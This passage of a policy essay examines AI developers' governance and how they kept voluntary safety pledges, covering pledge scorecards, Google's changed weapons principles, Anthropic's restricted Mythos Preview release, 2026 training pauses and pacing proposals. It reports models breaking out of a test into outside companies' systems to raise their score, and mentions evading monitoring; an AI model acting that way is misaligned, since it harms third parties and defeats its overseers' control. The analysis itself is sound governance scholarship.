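Directors may not protect the public even when the law lets them. Many American states allow directors to consider employees, customers and communities when they sell a company. In *For Whom Corporate Leaders Bargain* (2021), Lucian Bebchuk, Kobi Kastiel and Roberto Tallarita examined more than 100 sales of companies covered by such laws to private equity firms. The directors negotiated gains for shareholders, and often for executives and themselves, but obtained very little protection for anyone else. Bebchuk and Tallarita had found a similar gap between words and conduct after the heads of large American companies signed a 2019 statement promising to serve all their stakeholders. Of the 48 companies that answered the researchers, only one said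 its board had approved the decision to sign.

These results give good reason to doubt that public benefit status alone would restrain Anthropic. They apply only imperfectly to Anthropic, because Delaware requires, not just allows, the directors of a public benefit corporation to balance interests. A more important difference is that shareholders chose the directors in the study, and Anthropic created the trust to change that. The findings therefore support its reasons for having a trust, but they are not evidence of whether this one will work.

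The other idea is that a company can do well under owners who are not seeking profit for themselves. The best evidence comes from Denmark, where foundations control large businesses such as the drugmaker Novo Nordisk and the brewer Carlsberg. In their 2018 study *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners*, the economist Steen Thomsen and three colleagues found that Danish companies owned by foundations survived longer, borrowed less and replaced their managers less often than other Danish companies. One would expect this from patient owners, although foundations may also have ended up with companies that were already stable.

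*Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership*, a 2013 paper by Henry Hansmann and Thomsen, examined 113 foundation-owned Danish companies between 2003 and 2008 and found that they performed better when the foundation's governance was more independent of their own. By this standard Anthropic's trust, whose trustees don't sit on the company's board, looks better than OpenAI's foundation, which shares most of its directors with the business. The founders' influence over the seventh director reduces the trust's independence from the company.

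Hansmann and Thomsen measured financial performance, however, and a profitable company can still be dangerous. Danish foundations also tend to own much of the business and live off its dividends, and a public authority supervises them. Anthropic's trust owns one share that pays no dividends, and no regulator has a comparable duty to check whether its trustees are doing their job. The trustees are freer than a Danish foundation to give up profit for safety, but they lack its money and, without the seventh director, its control of the company.

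## Industry-wide safety pledges and how many were kept

OpenAI and Anthropic are unusual companies, so their records alone can't show whether a special mission or legal form helps a company keep its promises. Two sets of voluntary safety pledges allow a wider comparison, because ordinary companies such as Google, Microsoft and Meta also signed them. The White House obtained one set in 2023, and the British and South Korean governments obtained the other at a summit in Seoul in 2024.

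### What the companies promised

| | White House commitments | Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories | Seven companies in July 2023, eight more in September 2023, Apple in July 2024 | 16 organisations in May 2024, later 20 |
| Main promises | Test models for dangers, share information about risks, protect model weights, reward outsiders who find flaws, label AI-made sound and images, report on capabilities and safety, study social risks, apply AI to major problems | Publish a safety framework that sets thresholds for intolerable risk, and don't build or release a model if its risks can't stay below them |
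| Deadline | None; the pledges last until regulations cover the same issues | The AI summit in France, February 2025 |
| Penalty | None | None |

The White House pledges are vague. As Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, companies committed "generally" to goals such as protecting children, and the three-page text doesn't specify how much a company must do to meet them. At first the pledges covered only models more powerful than any then available, so a company behind the frontier had promised very little. The September version covered any model more powerful than the company's own best.

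The most demanding Seoul pledge resembles Anthropic's original promise to pause. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived by AGORA, commits signatories "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they can't keep its risks below their thresholds. It makes no exception for a company whose rivals are careless. But each company sets its own thresholds and may change its approach if it publicly explains why. A company could arguably comply by raising a threshold it was about to cross.

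### Scoring the White House pledges

Wang and colleagues turned the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company earned a point on an indicator only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what it promised. Two researchers separately scored all 16 companies on every indicator. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores and settled the rest in discussion with their colleagues.

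The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

Companies scored highest on labelling AI-made sound and images, averaging 92%. Half of them make no models that produce sound or images, so they mostly got these points automatically. The other half averaged 84%, still higher than the average for any other commitment.

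The companies did worst on their pledge to protect model weights from theft. Wang and colleagues give the average score as 17% in their abstract and 23% in their results. The figures differ because the lower one gives Palantir zero and the higher one gives it full marks.

The individual indicators suggest companies mostly kept promises that were also good for business. All 16 described what their models could do, which helps to sell them, but only five published safety evaluations. Protecting model weights costs money and makes researchers' work less convenient, and customers can't see when it succeeds. Companies may also have scored low on protecting weights because they didn't want to tell thieves how they guard their models. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each published enough to earn two of the three points, so other companies could probably have disclosed more without helping thieves.

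### Who published a safety framework

Publishing a framework was the easiest Seoul pledge to check. The watchdog group The Midas Project (2025) found that 10 of the original 16 signatories had not publicly fulfilled every part of the commitment by the February 2025 deadline. It gave its highest grade, a B-, to Anthropic and an F to six companies.

The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) page records that officials added several companies on 7 February 2025, three days before the deadline, the French summit. By December 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices. The other six, including Inflection AI and the French company Mistral, had published nothing.

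The deadline probably helped, since companies announced more than half of the 12 frameworks in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). But there was no penalty for missing the deadline. Mistral and the Chinese company Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no framework in June 2026, almost 16 months late.

### The 2026 AI Safety Index

The Seoul pledge not to build models with intolerable risks is harder to check, because outsiders cannot easily tell when it applies. The best recent evidence comes from the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tries to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The institute collected evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June 2026 and asked seven outside experts to grade nine companies in six areas.

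Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+ (2.66 on a scale where an A is worth 4). OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C (2.28 and 2.01), and Meta got a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D-, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company did better than a D+ in existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that could match or exceed human abilities.

The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Another objected that OpenAI's framework lets it adjust its requirements based on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have built a durable replacement.

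Whether these four companies broke the Seoul pledge depends on how one interprets its provision allowing them to change their approach. Anthropic explained its change publicly, as the pledge requires. But the provision seems meant to let companies update their methods as the science improves. If it also lets them drop the promise to stop, that promise never constrained them much.

### How secrecy affects the scores

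These scores depend mostly on what companies choose to disclose. The Future of Life Institute concedes that it can't verify most company claims and has to assume official reports are truthful. A careless company that discloses a lot can therefore score higher than a careful one that discloses little.

The institute's ratings of whistleblowing policies depend partly on whether a company answered its survey, and four of the nine companies didn't. Google scored 5.6 out of 10, almost the same as Anthropic (5.7) and OpenAI (5.4), although it has no public policy comparable to theirs. It earned many of its points by describing its policy in the survey. A company with an identical policy that ignored the survey would have scored much lower.

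The White House study has a similar weakness. Wang and colleagues gave a company credit for a helpful step even if it also did something that undermined that step. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its partnerships with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents some abuse from being detected. OpenAI earned a point for advancing safety research, although it apparently never gave its Superalignment team the computing power it had promised.

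The institute's own views also affect what it counts. One of its 37 indicators is whether a company endorsed a call the institute organised in October 2025 to prohibit superintelligence, and another is whether the company answered the institute's survey. Chinese companies may score poorly partly because they rely on legal requirements, while American companies publish voluntary promises.

A low score is good evidence that the public can't check a promise, but weaker evidence that the company broke it. The scores are most reliable when the promise was to publish something.

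### Did missions and legal forms help?

Four companies with special legal forms made at least one set of pledges: OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection AI, which is a public benefit corporation, and xAI, which gave up public benefit status in the month of the Seoul summit. The table compares them with four ordinary companies. The "security and testing" column counts only the 12 White House indicators on testing models for danger, sharing information, protecting weights and rewarding outsiders who find flaws.

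| Company | Legal form | White House score, out of 30 | Security and testing, out of 12 | Seoul framework by December 2025 | 2026 index grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Nonprofit control | 25 | 11 | Yes | C |
| Anthropic | Benefit corporation with a trust | 24 | 11 | Yes | C+ |
| Google | Ordinary | 23 | 7 | Yes | C |
| Microsoft | Ordinary | 22 | 8 | Yes | Not graded |
| Meta | Ordinary | 20 | 6 | Yes | D+ |
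| Amazon | Ordinary | 20 | 6 | Yes | Not graded |
| Inflection AI | Benefit corporation | 11 | 2 | No | Not graded |
| xAI | Former benefit corporation | Did not sign | Did not sign | Yes | F |

OpenAI and Anthropic have the two highest White House scores, but Google is only one indicator behind Anthropic and two behind OpenAI. The researchers initially disagreed on about a quarter of all scores, so a gap that small means very little. The gap is larger on security and testing, where OpenAI and Anthropic each earned 11 of 12 points and no ordinary company in the table earned more than 8. The two were also the only signatories with agreements that gave the US government's AI Safety Institute access to their models for testing.

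Inflection and xAI do not fit the pattern. The three White House signatories with special corporate forms (OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection) averaged 67%, against about 50% for the other 13. Three companies picked at random from the 16 would average at least 67% about one time in ten, which is too often to rule out luck. Inflection lost most of its staff to Microsoft in March 2024, so its low score may show only that few people were left to write safety documents.

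Membership in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for companies with the most advanced models, predicts the scores much better than legal form does. Its six members averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%. Within the forum, OpenAI and Anthropic averaged 82%, and the four ordinary companies averaged 71%. Companies at the frontier have more money for safety staff and face more questions from journalists and officials, whatever their legal form.

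The index can't settle the question either, partly because a company's legal structure counts directly toward its grade. One of the four governance indicators is whether a company has enforceable commitments to put safety before profit. Without governance, the other five area grades average about 2.5 for Anthropic, 2.1 for OpenAI and 2.0 for Google DeepMind. Anthropic keeps most of its lead, but OpenAI's nonprofit control has no visible advantage over Google's ordinary corporate structure.

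Even a clear lead wouldn't prove that legal structure caused it, because founders who worry about catastrophe are more likely to choose an unusual structure and might have kept the same promises without one. Anthropic's record on security and testing is moderately good evidence that a company founded by such people behaves better on precautions that don't seriously hurt its business. But Anthropic and OpenAI retreated, along with Google and Meta, from the promise to pause, which could have hurt their businesses the most.

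### Google DeepMind's bid for independence

Google DeepMind is the most useful comparison because it builds frontier models without a benefit-corporation form or a trust. But Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold just over half of the votes in its parent company, Alphabet, so outside investors can't force them to chase quick profits. The comparison therefore mainly tests whether a legally protected mission helps.

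Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 and sold it to Google in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. As conditions of the sale, Google agreed to set up an ethics board and not to use DeepMind's technology for military or intelligence purposes. The Economist's sister magazine *1843* reported in 2019 that a written agreement gave the board control of any AGI that DeepMind built. If so, the founders had secured a stronger promise about AGI than OpenAI's foundation has today. But Google never disclosed who sat on the board, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it did anything.

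DeepMind's founders then spent years negotiating for more independence from Google. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that they had wanted a legal structure like a nonprofit's, because they thought no single company should control powerful AI. Hassabis had told staff a month earlier that the talks were over. A board of mostly senior Google executives would review the ethics of DeepMind's work.

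Google had a reasonable case for refusing. It had funded years of research that lost hundreds of millions of pounds, and in 2019 it wrote off £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed. Few owners would spend that much and then give up control of the results. Anthropic's founders were able to set up their trust because they designed it before outside investors could dictate terms. By the time DeepMind's founders asked for independence, they had already sold the company and had little to bargain with except their willingness to leave.

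In 2023, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain, and made the combined group responsible for its most important models. In 2026, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers still found it unclear which body at Google could stop a release without executives' agreement. At OpenAI, the foundation's safety committee has that power on paper.

### The pledge on weapons and surveillance

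Google made a much more specific promise in June 2018. Thousands of employees had protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used Google's AI to analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew the contract and published AI Principles that listed uses it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms.

Google kept this promise for a time. In October 2018 it withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit its AI principles. It also said it lacked some of the required government certifications, so it may have given up less than it appeared to.

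On 4 February 2025 Google removed the list. In a blog post that day, Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, argued that AI had become a general-purpose technology used by billions of people and that the world had changed since 2018. They described a global competition for leadership in AI, wrote that "democracies should lead in AI development", and called for companies and governments that share democratic values to work together on AI that supports national security. In the new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for international law and human rights.

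This is a serious argument, because a democracy may need good military AI, and a company that refuses to supply it leaves the work to others. But the new principles are much less precise, so an outsider would find it harder to identify a failure of "appropriate" oversight than a prohibited weapons project. Google's leaders could also make the change without outside consent. In May 2024, nearly 200 DeepMind employees had signed a letter unsuccessfully asking Google to end its military contracts. In 2026, a former DeepMind engineer told a British employment tribunal that Google had unfairly dismissed him for protesting against its work for Israel. Google disputes his account.

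Special legal structures did not stop other developers from making similar changes. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta also reversed earlier bans on military use between 2024 and 2026, although Anthropic kept limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

### The late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025 without a safety report. It had promised in the White House commitments to publish reports on significant new models, and at Seoul to be open about how it assessed risks. On 16 April it published a short document that critics thought had too little detail, and later that month it published a fuller one.

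Google said that the March version was an experimental release meant to gather feedback, and that it had already tested the model for safety. It planned to publish the documentation when the model became generally available. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers, including the British government's AI Security Institute, had examined the model.

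Google's explanation that the model was "experimental" is less convincing because the release wasn't a small trial. Members of the public could use the model within days, and the label didn't change any danger it posed. Still, a delay of a few weeks is a minor breach compared with never publishing, and Google eventually supplied the missing information.

OpenAI, a mission-driven rival, similarly released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report, on the grounds that it was not a frontier model. Both companies decided for themselves which releases their promises covered, since neither set of pledges named anyone else to decide.

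## Withheld models, paused training and the call for a joint slowdown in 2026

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI also gave up money or time for precautions that neither set of industry pledges clearly required. Anthropic kept a powerful model off the open market, and both companies stopped some of their training after their models attacked outside systems. Their leaders then asked governments to help slow the whole industry. These are the best examples of developers making sacrifices for safety, so it matters how much they gave up and what they got in return.

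### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit security flaws that people had missed in widely used software for nearly two decades. The news pushed the Trump administration to act as the industry's gatekeeper, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Anthropic decided not to sell the model to the public because attackers could use it as easily as defenders.

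Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and several other large companies access to the model, along with about 40 more organisations that maintain important software, so that they could repair their systems first. It also offered up to $100 million of free use. In the first weeks the model found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, and patching them became the bottleneck.

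The restriction must have cost Anthropic some sales, but outsiders can't calculate how many without knowing what the company would have charged and whether it had the computing power to serve many more customers. The loss also lasted only months, since Anthropic had released two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, by July. Export controls then took both offline for several weeks, as Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, so Anthropic did not choose to lose sales in those weeks.

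Anthropic could use Mythos Preview for its own research while it kept the model off the market. In March 2026 it polled 130 members of its research teams. The median respondent estimated that the model let them produce about four times as much as they could without any AI, though Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Its advantage over rivals would have been smaller, because they had AI models too. If the best model available to a rival tripled its researchers' output, Mythos Preview would have put Anthropic ahead by about a third. That is a large advantage in a race, and a general release would have shared it with competitors, so withholding a model for safety can also increase a company's lead.

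Anthropic may have gained in other ways. The companies in Project Glasswing include some of its largest suppliers and potential customers, who got early use of a model their competitors couldn't buy. Declaring a product too dangerous to sell also advertises it. Tom's Hardware recalled the claim with some scepticism when Anthropic suggested an industry-wide pause two months later.

In November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had many times given up "revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026) replied in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the company sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the short term and sometimes doesn't, and that at other times circumstances force its decisions in ways that are hard for outsiders to see. The evidence that Anthropic showed foresight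 with Mythos Preview is better than the evidence that it made a sacrifice. The company restricted the model before anyone had used it to cause a disaster, but nobody has shown that Anthropic ended up worse off.

### Two training pauses

The training pauses of summer 2026 were different, because they stopped the work that keeps a developer at the frontier.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Models broke out of an internal test and into outside companies' systems | Two incidents that came to light in late July, one of them during a British government cybersecurity test |
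| Scope | Some frontier training | Training of unreleased models |
| Length | Two weeks | Several weeks |
| New controls | Alerts to staff within 30 minutes, and an automatic stop if nobody resolves them | Automatic blocking of attempts to escape a test, and much less internet access for its computing clusters |

Most of the details here come from Nolan (2026), *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. OpenAI disclosed its incident on 21 July. Its models had broken into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, while trying to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. Altman told reporters at the end of July that the incident had forced OpenAI to pause training. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported on 18 August that the company was also moving resources to safety.

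Altman and Brockman later wrote that OpenAI had paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September "at a real competitive cost", according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). This may have been the August pause or a separate one.

The progress lost to the pauses can be estimated roughly. Anthropic estimates that the length of the tasks AI models can reliably complete has been doubling about every four months. At that rate, a company that made no progress for two weeks would end up with a model that handles tasks about 8% shorter than it otherwise could, or about 21% shorter after six weeks. Both pauses were partial, so the real losses were probably smaller. Anthropic and OpenAI also paused within weeks of each other, which limited how far either could fall behind the other.

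OpenAI's pause did not stop it from launching products either. It released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) notes that the launch came with talk of a "generational leap" towards AGI. The pause affected models still in training, so any cost may have appeared later. Altman acknowledged that the shift to safety would cost something but thought it was worth it to maintain confidence that American companies were developing AI responsibly, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026). Such confidence also has commercial value.

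Both pauses were reactions. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion into its systems days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests. After that, OpenAI could hardly have carried on as before, whatever its time horizon. Still, it paused after an incident in which nobody was hurt, which is better than waiting for a disaster. A company that cared only about the next quarter might have fixed the flaw and kept training.

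Foresight would have meant deciding in advance what would trigger a pause, and then following that rule. OpenAI had such a rule in its safety policy, under which it has pledged to halt development at a "critical" threshold of risk until it has better controls. Nolan reports that several outside experts thought the July incident might have crossed the threshold, and that OpenAI had not confirmed whether it had. Pausing without determining whether the threshold was crossed leaves the company free to decide differently next time.

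In February, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, but it later paused anyway. This is to its credit and shows that a company can stop for a few weeks without having promised to. But neither its rivals nor the public could have counted on the pause. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needs predictable and verifiable pacing, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

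### What the companies and their staff asked for

Anthropic had raised the idea of a joint slowdown before the incidents. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark published *When AI builds itself* on 4 June for the company's research arm, the Anthropic Institute. They warned that AI might become able to design and train its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. Claude was already writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its codebase.

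Favaro and Clark argued that the world should "have the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development, so that safety research and institutions could catch up. They did not ask any company to stop at that time or promise that Anthropic would stop first, although Fortune (2026) described them as urging an industry-wide pause. They wrote only that Anthropic would expect to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. In their view, one company pausing alone "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider public deliberation they wanted.

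Employees took up the request in a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed its incident. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. They did not ask for a slowdown yet, specify what should trigger one, or propose a law. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the signatories he had talked to "don't want a pause", only the ability to pause later with a third party's support.

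*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) reproduces the list from the day of publication, with 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic employed 533 of them, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta's AI division. A day later the count had reached 1,224, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, which lists only OpenAI and Anthropic as corporate endorsers, although many Google and Meta employees had signed. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped with the wording. Support was therefore broad but uneven, with nearly half of the early signatories coming from Anthropic.

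In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, turned the general request into three steps:

- Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators lasting access to its work, much like that of an employee.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law requires it.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

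Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step whatever its rivals did. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman soon said OpenAI would match it.

Amodei wanted to gain an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, but he said pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". In November he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". That is hard to reconcile with Favaro and Clark's wish for the option of a temporary pause, though perhaps Amodei was rejecting only a long or general halt. A government that designed its controls around Amodei's idea of pacing might be able to slow the industry but not stop it.

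### What a verified slowdown would need

Favaro and Clark say a pause would require several well-funded developers in different countries to stop under the same terms, each with proof that the others had stopped. The agreement would have to specify what triggers the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. They cite a nuclear arms treaty as evidence that countries can verify compliance, but note that the infrastructure and trust behind such treaties took decades to build. Training runs are also far easier to hide than missile silos.

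The race payoff table shows how reliably checks would have to detect cheating. If the other company restrains itself, a company gets 3 for keeping the deal and 4 for cheating unnoticed. If the other company notices in time and races too, the cheater gets only 2. Keeping the deal is therefore better whenever the chance of timely detection is above one half. If undetected cheating wins the whole race, and this is worth 10, the chance has to be above seven in eight.

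On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that AI companies agree on limits, based on pretraining loss and other measurements, that none of them would cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict the next fragment of a text. Loss measures how badly it predicts, so lower is better. The Rupture Brief reports that OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and that its models began solving open mathematical problems once the loss had fallen to about 0.76. If these figures use natural logarithms, GPT-3.5's uncertainty was equivalent to a choice between about 2.7 equally likely fragments, and the later models' to a choice between about 2.1.

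Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic on 4 December. He welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's loss curve, but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later training stage in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, yet they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

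Companies could also make a model's loss look worse while keeping the model nearly as useful. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a model could surely be extremely capable without using the letter Z. If one fragment in 500 contains a Z, and a developer trains its model to give those fragments a probability of one in a trillion, the average loss would rise by about 0.055, which is almost a quarter of the improvement from 0.99 to 0.76.

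Kaplan still worries that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous. Anthropic has evidence that flaws in its reinforcement learning tasks contributed to the recent incidents. Kaplan proposes measuring three things besides loss: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Together, these measures would be harder to game than loss alone. But the capability index is Anthropic's own, and each company measures loss on its own private code, so the companies don't yet have a common scale.

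**Monitoring.** Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers three figures to track: how much AI research AI does itself, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Embedded evaluators could check these figures. Anthropic could redact the evidence in METR's study, but evaluators in a joint slowdown would need the right to tell rivals, or at least a neutral body, what they had found.

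Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose basing a slowdown on that last figure. Companies would log every job run on their computers and have the logs audited. In their example, research on new capabilities falls from 66% of a company's computing power to 20%, and serving customers takes 51%. The slowdown might cost companies less than they fear, because they could sell the computing power they stopped using for research. Dean and Larsen think basic logs would be too easy to cheat, but better auditing could reduce the error to about 6%.

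Neither method would find a developer that stayed outside the agreement. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. In a comment on the forum LessWrong (*backslashN's Shortform*), backslashN (2026) infers that computers too small for anyone to monitor may soon be able to train dangerous models. That worry seems right for the long run, though a developer would also need methods that Anthropic keeps secret.

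There has been less progress on who would decide when companies pause and resume. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed the most developed scheme. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses work on it and notifies the others, who pause work on similar models. They investigate the danger, reduce it, and resume once they meet agreed safety thresholds. In one version, a common auditor runs the tests and calls the pauses. Pachocki would let companies resume when monitoring reaches a "certain concrete milestone", but someone still has to choose the milestone and judge whether a company has met it. If every company judges for itself, the one most eager to resume will probably decide that it has met the milestone.

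### Antitrust law and the request for a waiver

American law may prohibit the agreement that would make a slowdown work. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that the Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they treat a few kinds as illegal per se, whatever their justification. Agreements to limit output are usually illegal per se, and a joint pause is on its face such an agreement.

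The legal risk of a pause depends on its design. A company that pauses by itself makes no agreement, so the pauses of summer 2026 should raise little concern. A formal pact carries the most risk. Separate contracts with a common auditor are easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still hold back another company's products. Felstead's most important point is that the commitments, notification, verification and penalties that make a pause effective are also good evidence of an illegal agreement.

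Safety might not be a defence even if a court agreed to weigh it. In an earlier case, engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition endangered the public. The Supreme Court called this a "frontal assault" on the policy behind the Act. Felstead thinks judges might be more sympathetic to catastrophic AI risks, but a company's lawyers would have to plan for years of litigation and for damages of three times the harm.

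Amodei wrote in September that companies would need a narrow antitrust waiver for certain conversations about safety. Two days later Altman said that OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or legislation. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, then confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google for several weeks. Amodei and Altman may not disagree much about the law. Companies can share safety research with little legal risk, but the risk grows as they move towards agreeing on how fast to develop AI.

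On 18 September four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the AI business of Elon Musk's SpaceX. They allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, and they want triple damages and a court order against the agreement. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the complaint contains no leaked documents. The subscribers argue that the companies' leaders proposed, accepted and confirmed the agreement in public. They don't claim that the safety concerns are fake. They treat Amodei's remark about a waiver as a sign that the companies knew the legal risk, and Altman's refusal to wait for one as a sign of intent.

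The plaintiffs still have to prove an agreement, and executives' praise for the same essay may not be enough. Lehane's account of several weeks of talks probably helps their case more. Whatever the outcome, the suit makes the legal obstacle to a joint slowdown more believable, because companies that had only talked about slowing down were sued within a week.

Some people who want stricter rules for AI companies also criticize the waiver. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for it a ruse. Felstead doesn't want a general exemption either, and suggests that regulators explain which kinds of safety cooperation they would allow. A law ordering developers to stop at certain thresholds would solve most of the problem, because developers who stopped to comply with it would not be conspiring.

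Antitrust law allows a company to let in evaluators, publish its loss, set its own trigger for a pause, or slow down alone. It therefore does not explain why companies haven't done more by themselves, and the obstacle to slowing down alone is competition.

### Concern, regulation or publicity

Observers explain the companies' behaviour in three ways. The companies may sincerely worry about the long term but be unable to act alone, they may want regulation that favours them, or they may want attention before selling shares.

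Race pressure fits the sequence of events well. The companies accepted short pauses and outside evaluators on their own, but asked for help with the slowdown that might have lost them their place at the frontier. The 267 anonymous signatories gained no publicity from signing. Before the joint proposals took shape, Pachocki wrote that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". It would be odd for a chief scientist to include his own company in that judgement just to sell its products. But even if the companies were sincere, they risked little by proposing a slowdown that depended on everyone else joining.

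The suspicion that regulation would favor leading AI companies deserves more attention than they usually give it. *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, argues that restrictions on open models and a federal power to block unsafe ones would protect incumbents. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked to slow it. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

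A leading developer gives up more by backing a common ceiling on capability than by backing a common limit on the rate of progress. If everyone has to advance at half speed, a rival six months behind needs a year to reach the leader's current position, so the lead lasts longer. If everyone has to stop at the same level of capability, the rival catches up. Pachocki's limits are closer to a ceiling, while Amodei's second step refers to the rate of progress.

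Regulation could help Anthropic, because large companies can afford audits more easily than small ones. But other parts of Amodei's plan don't suit a company looking for protection. He wants AI companies to remain liable for harm even when they have obeyed the rules, which would expose Anthropic to lawsuits. He also wants federal law to be a minimum that states can mostly exceed, which would expose it to stricter state laws.

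The timing partly supports the publicity explanation. Anthropic published its June essay as it prepared to go public, and Nolan observed in September that both companies were reportedly preparing trillion-dollar listings. A warning that a product may soon build its own successor also makes the product look remarkable to investors. The warning evidently didn't deter them, since Anthropic's shares sold for more than expected.

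Yet Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve and his proposals more than two weeks after the company sold its shares. If the campaign had existed only to promote the sale, Anthropic would have had little reason to continue it, particularly with a lawsuit pending. OpenAI hasn't listed its shares yet, so the same test can't be applied to it.

Sincere concern is probably the main motive for many of the people involved, and commercial interest probably influences which remedies their companies prefer. It is hard to tell the two motives apart from the companies' actions so far, because most of those actions required little sacrifice or had commercial benefits. A leading developer accepting a ceiling that let its rivals catch up would be much stronger evidence of sincere concern.

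### Asking governments for the brake

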